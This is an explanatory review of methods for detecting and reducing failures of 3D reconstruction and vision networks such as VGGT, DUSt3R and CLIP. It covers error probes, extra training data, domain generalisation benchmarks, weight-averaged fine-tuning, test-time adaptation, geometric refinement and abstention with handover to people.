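The confidence of VGGT's point maps separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.797. VGGT still failed on 12% of the pairs in the more confident half. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses VGGT's internal features, on examples of failures. The probe's AUROC was 0.935 on kinds of scene it had not seen in training. A classifier that used all of VGGT's outputs reached only 0.777, so VGGT's features contain information about its errors that its outputs lack. This information appears in the middle layers, roughly where Bratulić and colleagues found that VGGT starts to represent the geometry between two photographs.

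The probe caught 88% of the failures, and 79% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 13% of the good pairs. If only 2% of pairs failed, which is close to VGGT's failure rate on ordinary landmark photographs, about one alarm in eight would be correct.

The probe's accuracy also depends on the kind of failure it was trained on. On pairs of indoor photographs, VGGT's errors were mostly in estimating the direction of the camera's movement, often because the camera had moved less than 20 cm. The HardMatch probe's AUROC for these errors was 0.44, slightly worse than chance. A probe trained on indoor failures reached 0.91.

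The probe was no longer clearly better than VGGT's confidence at finding errors when VGGT processed 16 landmark photographs at once instead of two. The share of pairs with a rotation error above 5° also fell, from 3.6% to 0.3%. The sets of 191 aerial photographs in which VGGT repeated whole buildings would be a harder test.

Srinivasan and Nordström also tried using the probe to decide when to replace VGGT's answer with one from LoMa, a dedicated image matcher. LoMa scored 50.8% and VGGT 19.9% for agreement with the marked points to within 10 pixels. Always choosing the better answer for each pair would have scored only 52.1%, so a user with time to run LoMa could simply use it for every pair. In the botanical garden, however, SfM with LoMa finished only five to seven of the ten sequences, depending on the camera setup, while VGGT returned a result for all ten.

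## Trials of methods that reduce the failures

Srinivasan and Nordström's probe can indicate that VGGT has probably misplaced a camera, but it cannot correct the error. Other researchers have tried to make such errors less common by changing a network's training data, its training method, or how its output is processed.

### More varied training data

VGGT-Ω is the largest trial of extra training data for reconstruction. Its 4 million labelled sequences include about 800,000 that Wang and colleagues selected from 40 million videos. To label these videos, the researchers matched points between frames using classical SIFT features and three learned methods, ignoring people, cars and other things that might move. COLMAP then computed cameras and depths, starting from VGGT's estimates where good matches were scarce. The researchers dropped any sequence in which fewer than 5% of pixels had a depth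 that agreed between frames. They also checked 1,000 sequences by hand and trained a classifier on them to remove other doubtful ones.

The researchers also used 18 million videos without labels, by training one copy of the network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Both copies receive the same frames, but with different random changes: altered colours, blur, rotations by multiples of 90°, masked patches and a shuffled frame order. The student learns to match the teacher's cameras, depths and internal features. After each step, the teacher's weights θ_T move slightly towards the student's weights θ_S:

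θ_T ← m θ_T + (1 − m) θ_S

With m = 0.99, for example, the teacher moves 1% of the way toward the student. The two copies' outputs could match perfectly if both gave every scene the same depth, so the researchers froze the layers that produce cameras and depths to prevent this. This training can teach the network to treat a blurred or rotated hedge as the same hedge, but it can't correct a mistake that the teacher makes in every version of the image.

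Using unlabelled videos for 10% of the training steps lowered the average point error from 0.073 to 0.070. Wang and colleagues also report better results on unfamiliar data but give no numbers for them.

The whole package improved on VGGT by much more. The table shows camera scores out of 100 on photographs of real scenes (ETH3D) and an animated film (Sintel). The score gives credit only for errors below 3°.

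| Model | ETH3D | Sintel |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| VGGT-Ω, 1 billion weights | 49.8 | 35.3 |
| VGGT-Ω, 10 billion weights | 56.3 | 40.0 |

More data explains only part of VGGT-Ω's improvement over VGGT. VGGT-Ω also has a different architecture, different losses and newer starting weights from DINOv3, and its largest version gains further from its size. In the experiment that varied only the data, the error fell from 0.275 to 0.073, but the starting point was about 2,000 sequences, far fewer than VGGT was trained on. If each tenfold increase cut the error by the same factor, the error at 200,000 sequences would have been about 0.11, and the remaining increase in data would account for only a fifth of the total drop. Training VGGT's old architecture on the new data would directly measure how much the data contributed.

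### Training on the target scenes

Training a network further on the kind of scene where it will be used takes much less data. In *Training Deep Stereo Matching Networks on Tree Branch Imagery*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) took ten stereo networks already trained on the rendered Scene Flow images, trained them further on 4,250 image pairs from the pine forest in Canterbury, and tested them on 532 other pairs from the forest. The forest had no laser measurements to serve as labels, so the researchers used DEFOM's disparity maps instead.

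The paper's main score, structural similarity, compares each network's disparity maps with DEFOM's as images, and identical maps score 1. BANet-3D scored highest, at 0.883, and DeepPruner lowest, at 0.720. These high scores show only that other networks can learn to imitate DEFOM, though the paper presents them as confirmation that DEFOM's maps are good training labels.

The paper also gives no scores from before the forest training, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Running the original networks on the same 532 pairs would have provided these scores with little extra work.

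Nor does structural similarity tell a drone how far away a branch is. With a focal length f of 700 pixels and a baseline B of 6.3 cm, the figures that Lin and colleagues give, an error of one pixel changes the depth by roughly

ΔZ = Z² / (fB)

This error is 2.3 cm at 1 m and 9 cm at 2 m, but pruning requires centimetre accuracy. (The paper gives 2.3 cm for a branch at 1.5 m, where the formula gives 5.1 cm.) The flights tested speed, heat and power consumption. On the drone's computer, BANet-3D processed 0.71 image pairs per second. AnyNet processed 7 per second but merged neighbouring branches.

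Vuong, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *AerialMegaDepth*, trained DUSt3R on aerial and ground-level images of the same landmarks. The ground-level images are real photographs, and the aerial views are rendered from 3D models. The set has 132,000 images of 137 landmarks, all in shared coordinates. Before this training, DUSt3R estimated the rotation between the two cameras to within 5° for fewer than 5% of aerial-ground pairs. Afterwards, it did so for nearly 56%.

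In *AI-Based Camera Pose Estimation on Mixed Aerial and Ground Images*, Zeng, Goo and Boehm tested the retrained DUSt3R on 10 aerial and 29 ground photographs of a London building. It returned positions for all 39 cameras, while COLMAP returned positions for 24, all on the ground. For those 24, the two methods' positions differed by about 10% of the diagonal of the reconstructed scene, after the researchers aligned the two sets as closely as possible.

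The London test gives clearer evidence of better coverage than of better accuracy. Zeng and colleagues write that they had no true camera positions, although one of their plots compares DUSt3R's estimates with reference positions and shows several large offsets. They also measured the share of each method's matches that fitted a single arrangement of two cameras. The median was 50% for DUSt3R and 16% for COLMAP, which they interpret as better matching across large changes of viewpoint. But the check covered 406 pairs of photographs, the number that 29 ground photographs can form, so it probably included no aerial photographs.

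### Augmentation and domain generalisation

A developer who has no images of the target scenes can alter the training images instead. This is called augmentation. Typical alterations are random crops, mirroring, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as removing features. A network trained on images of cows with the image colours randomly altered can no longer rely on the green of the grass, but it can still rely on the grass's texture. Augmentation therefore helps only if the developer chooses alterations that remove the misleading clue.

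Domain generalisation algorithms try to find the reliable clues automatically. They need training images from several known sources, or domains, such as different camera-trap sites. CORAL, for example, penalises differences between domains in the mean μ and covariance C of the network's features. For domains a and b, the loss is

L = average training loss + λ (‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖²)

Penalizing differences between sites' average features should discourage features that encode the background. But it can also make the network worse at telling animals apart. If one site has mostly deer and another mostly coyotes, their average features ought to differ, and the penalty pushes the network to reduce that difference.

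Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a benchmark called DomainBed to compare eight such algorithms with plain training on the pooled images. For each of seven datasets, they withheld one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the withheld one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. The table shows accuracy on withheld domains with the settings that worked best on the training domains. The camera-trap images come from Beery and colleagues.

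| Method | What it adds to plain training | Camera traps | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Nothing | 47.2% | 67.0% |
| CORAL | Similar feature statistics in all domains | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Mixup | Blends of images from different domains | 48.9% | 67.1% |
| DANN | Features from which a second network cannot tell the domain | 48.4% | 66.4% |
| IRM | Features for which one final layer is best in every domain | 47.9% | 66.0% |
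| Group DRO | More weight on domains with large errors | 47.0% | 65.5% |

No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average, partly because plain training did better than in earlier papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this improvement to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

Whether an algorithm works can also depend on how its settings are chosen. On a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy and plain training 58.5% when the researchers chose settings using labelled images from the withheld domain. When they used only the training domains, as a developer would have to, both scored about 52%.

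Later algorithms do somewhat better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on four of the datasets and reports 59.8% accuracy for plain training of a ResNet-50 and 61.9% for SAGM, the best algorithm it lists for that network. DeiT-S, a small transformer, also reaches 61.9% with plain training, but its accuracy on the camera traps is 5 points lower than ResNet-50's.

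Gains can also depend on how much of the network the developer trains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2 to 4 points for its method when the pretrained layers stay unchanged. When all layers could change, the method scored 95.0% and plain training 95.1%. The only withheld domain in that comparison was ordinary photographs, an easy case.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that average accuracy hides differences between the algorithms. A classifier that is right 70% of the time at each of three sites has the same average as one that scores 95%, 95% and 20%, but the second would be much less useful to a biologist at the third site.

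### Fine-tuning without losing what the network knew

Most developers now start from a pretrained network such as CLIP and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own images. This can make the network worse on unfamiliar images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only a new last layer.

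They explain the damage with a simple linear model. Suppose the right answer is y = x₁ + x₂, and the network computes

f(x) = v (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Pretraining has produced perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and only the last layer, v, still has to be learned. All the new training examples have x₂ = 0. Linear probing gives v = 1, which is correct for every input.

Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and changes v and b₁ together. It leaves b₂ unchanged because no training example depends on it. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at −1, and training stops when v × b₁ = 1, at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The network is then correct on all the training examples, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. Stopping training earlier does not avoid the error.

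A possible remedy, based on the model, is to do linear probing first and then fine-tune. In the example, v already equals 1 when fine-tuning begins, so nothing needs to change. Kumar and colleagues tested linear probing, fine-tuning, and the two in sequence on real images, with ten kinds of unfamiliar test set.

| Procedure | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
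| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning alone beat linear probing on two of the ten sets, both of which closely imitate the familiar images. This agrees with the theory, which applies when the shift is large and the pretrained features are good. Measurements inside one network support the theory less strongly, because fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images almost as much as those of familiar ones (0.0167 against 0.0188 on average).

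Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, repair the network after fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the original network, θ₀, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the logits. Suppose that for a sketch of a cow, the original CLIP gives "cow" a logit of 9 and "deer" 5, while the fine-tuned version gives them 5 and 6. With α = 0.5, the averages are 7 and 5.5, so the answer is "cow". The method works when the network that is right also has the larger gap between its top two logits. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern on average, with the original CLIP having the larger gap on unfamiliar images and the fine-tuned version on familiar ones.

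With several layers, averaging weights no longer equals averaging outputs. For example, a network that computes v × b × x gives 2x with weights (1, 2) and 2.64x with weights (1.2, 2.2). The average of those weights, (1.1, 2.1), gives 2.31x, which is close to the midpoint. But (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both give 2x, and their average gives zero. Two networks trained separately from random weights can resemble this second pair, and averaging their weights usually produces a network that doesn't work. Fine-tuning seems to keep a network close enough to its starting point for averaging to work, although nobody has proved this for real networks.

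| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 60.9% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 64.7% | 76.9% |

The average beat both networks on familiar and unfamiliar images. It also made the results less dependent on luck. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies on shifted images up to 8 points apart, so researchers could not use ordinary test scores to choose between the rates.

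Recent results mostly support weight averaging, within limits. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, a preprint from October 2026, fine-tuned a large image-text model on 200 kinds of bird. It reports that, in a single run, averaging raised accuracy on other bird categories from 71.6% to 82.3% without lowering it on the original 200. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) adjusts the fine-tuned weights before averaging and outperforms WiSE-FT on five shifted datasets.

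Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues argue in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) that repeatedly pulling a network back to its original weights during training can limit its performance where the original does badly, as CLIP does on the iWildCam camera-trap images. Averaging the weights after training can still help there. Wortsman and colleagues measured a gain of 6.2 points over fine-tuning alone. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on sketches, none of the existing methods in their first comparison beat the original CLIP on photographs, paintings and clip art.

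Results on DomainBed are similar when training starts from CLIP. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues repeated the benchmark on five datasets in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). They also split the test images by how well the original CLIP matched each one to a caption containing its correct label.

| Method | All images | Camera traps | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
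|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.5% | 33.2% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.5% | 39.0% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 39.6% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 66.3% | 38.5% | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 58.5% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Plain fine-tuning is no longer hard to beat, and on average it does worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. CLIPood, which averages its weights with the original CLIP's and keeps its outputs close to the original's, scores more than 12 points higher than plain fine-tuning, while Kumar's two-step procedure scores less than one point higher.

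Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly preserve what CLIP learned in pretraining. The poorly matched images are also inherently harder to classify, since even a model trained on the test domain gets 24% of them wrong. But CLIPood's accuracy is 19 points below that model's on poorly matched images and only 6 points below on well-matched ones, which supports their conclusion.

Training on labelled photographs from the test site raises accuracy on the camera traps to 92%, far higher than any algorithm achieves. Some of that advantage may come from near-identical frames, because a fixed camera takes many pictures of the same animal against the same background. Even so, a biologist who can label some photographs from a new site should probably do that before trying another algorithm.

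### Adapting after release

Test-time adaptation changes a network while it is in use, without labels. Tent, a widely used method from 2020, adjusts the layers that rescale a network's internal values. Such a layer turns a value z into

γ (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. Fog lowers contrast and shifts many internal values in the same way. Tent removes part of this shift by computing μ and σ from the current batch of images. It then adjusts γ and β to make the predictions more decisive, by reducing their entropy:

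H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

A prediction of 60% cow and 40% deer has an entropy of 0.67, and a prediction of 90% cow and 10% deer has an entropy of 0.33. On ImageNet-C, the set of artificially damaged photographs, Tent reduced the average error from about 60% to 44%.

Entropy is lowest when the network is certain, whether or not it is right. A network that calls every image a deer with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, so adaptation can end there. Niu and colleagues showed in 2023 that this collapse is a risk when batches are small, when several kinds of image damage are mixed, or when images of one class arrive together, as they would from a camera trap on a deer path. Their method, SAR, made adaptation much more stable by skipping images that would cause large, unreliable updates and by finding weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on the predictions.

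Gradual damage from adaptation is harder to prevent. Press and colleagues, also in 2023, tested adaptation methods on very long streams of changing images. All but one of the existing methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. Resetting the network to its original weights at regular intervals worked at least as well as the more elaborate methods. A reset limits how long an error can grow, but it also discards whatever the network has correctly learned from the new images.

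In reconstruction, the photographs provide a better signal than certainty, because they all show the same scene. Test3R, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this to DUSt3R. It takes three photographs and reconstructs the first one twice, once paired with the second and once paired with the third. The two results should agree, so Test3R minimises

L = ‖X(1, 2) − X(1, 3)‖

where X(1, 2) is the set of 3D points for photograph 1 when DUSt3R also receives photograph 2. It trains only a small set of extra inputs for each scene and leaves DUSt3R's own weights unchanged. Yuan and colleagues report better 3D points and depths than DUSt3R's on standard benchmarks.

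Test3R's loss is zero whenever the two pairs agree, even if both are wrong. If a hedge is 5 m away and the pairs place it at 5 m and 5.5 m, the loss can reach zero with both at 5 m, both at 5.5 m or both at any distance between. Matching details may favour the right answer if the photographs overlap well. If they hardly overlap, DUSt3R's output depends on what scenes usually look like, and both pairs can give the same wrong shape. Test3R should therefore help most with scattered, inconsistent errors, and least with the hard shifts in which both pairs are wrong in the same way.

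### Checking the geometry

Hybrid programs use a network where classical matching is weak, and equations where the network is imprecise. One kind replaces SIFT with learned matches and keeps the rest of structure from motion, as with RoMa v2 in the botanical garden. Zhang and colleagues point out that improving single components this way leaves the fragile step-by-step process intact. The program still stops if too few matches survive.

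Another kind of method starts with a network's camera estimates and refines them by bundle adjustment. In the original 2025 VGGT study, this raised a camera accuracy score on RealEstate10K, a set of home videos, from 85.3 to 93.5 out of 100, but increased the time per scene from about 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. Bundle adjustment can correct a camera estimate that is slightly off, but it needs enough correct matches and a starting point near the truth. If VGGT has built two copies of a house because of repeated windows, the wrong matches may be consistent with both copies.

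Wang and colleagues' method for labelling videos is a hybrid of this kind that ends with very strict checks. On Sintel, where the true cameras are known, its labels had a camera score, which counts errors up to 30°, of 96.4, compared with 62.1 for MegaSaM, a program for videos with moving objects. The comparison left out 8 of the 23 sequences because they had failed one program's checks or the other's. Discarding sequences that fail suits training data, since a missing label does less harm than a wrong one, but a surveyor who needs every scene would need another method for those that fail.

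### Abstaining and handing over to a person

For a system that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Srinivasan and Nordström's results on difficult pairs of photographs show how coverage and risk are related. The table is based on the assumption that a person handles every pair the system declines and gets 3% of them wrong.

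| Rule for accepting VGGT's cameras | Coverage | Risk | Errors after handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 35% | 35% |
| Accept the more confident half | 50% | 12% | 7.5% |
| Accept what the trained probe does not flag | 61% | 7% | 5.4% |

The last column is

coverage × risk + (1 − coverage) × the person's error rate

The probe accepts more pairs here than VGGT's confidence does, and makes fewer mistakes on them. A stricter threshold would lower the risk further but send more pairs to the person. On indoor photographs, where the same probe did no better than chance, declining 39% of the pairs would have left the risk roughly unchanged.

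Lower coverage does not guarantee lower risk when the images get harder. In Wu and colleagues' drone tests, about a quarter of the cameras that full-resolution COLMAP returned at 70% overlap missed the accuracy threshold. At 10% overlap it returned far fewer cameras, but almost four fifths of them missed the threshold, although the alignment with the ground truth may explain some of the misses. An acceptance threshold chosen on familiar images can therefore lead to a higher error rate than expected on harder ones.

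Handing a decision to a person also works only if that person has time and better information. A surveyor can return to a hedge with a laser scanner, but a driver who gets a warning just before a crash can do very little. In Baltimore County, police came to a school even after reviewers had cancelled a false gun alert.
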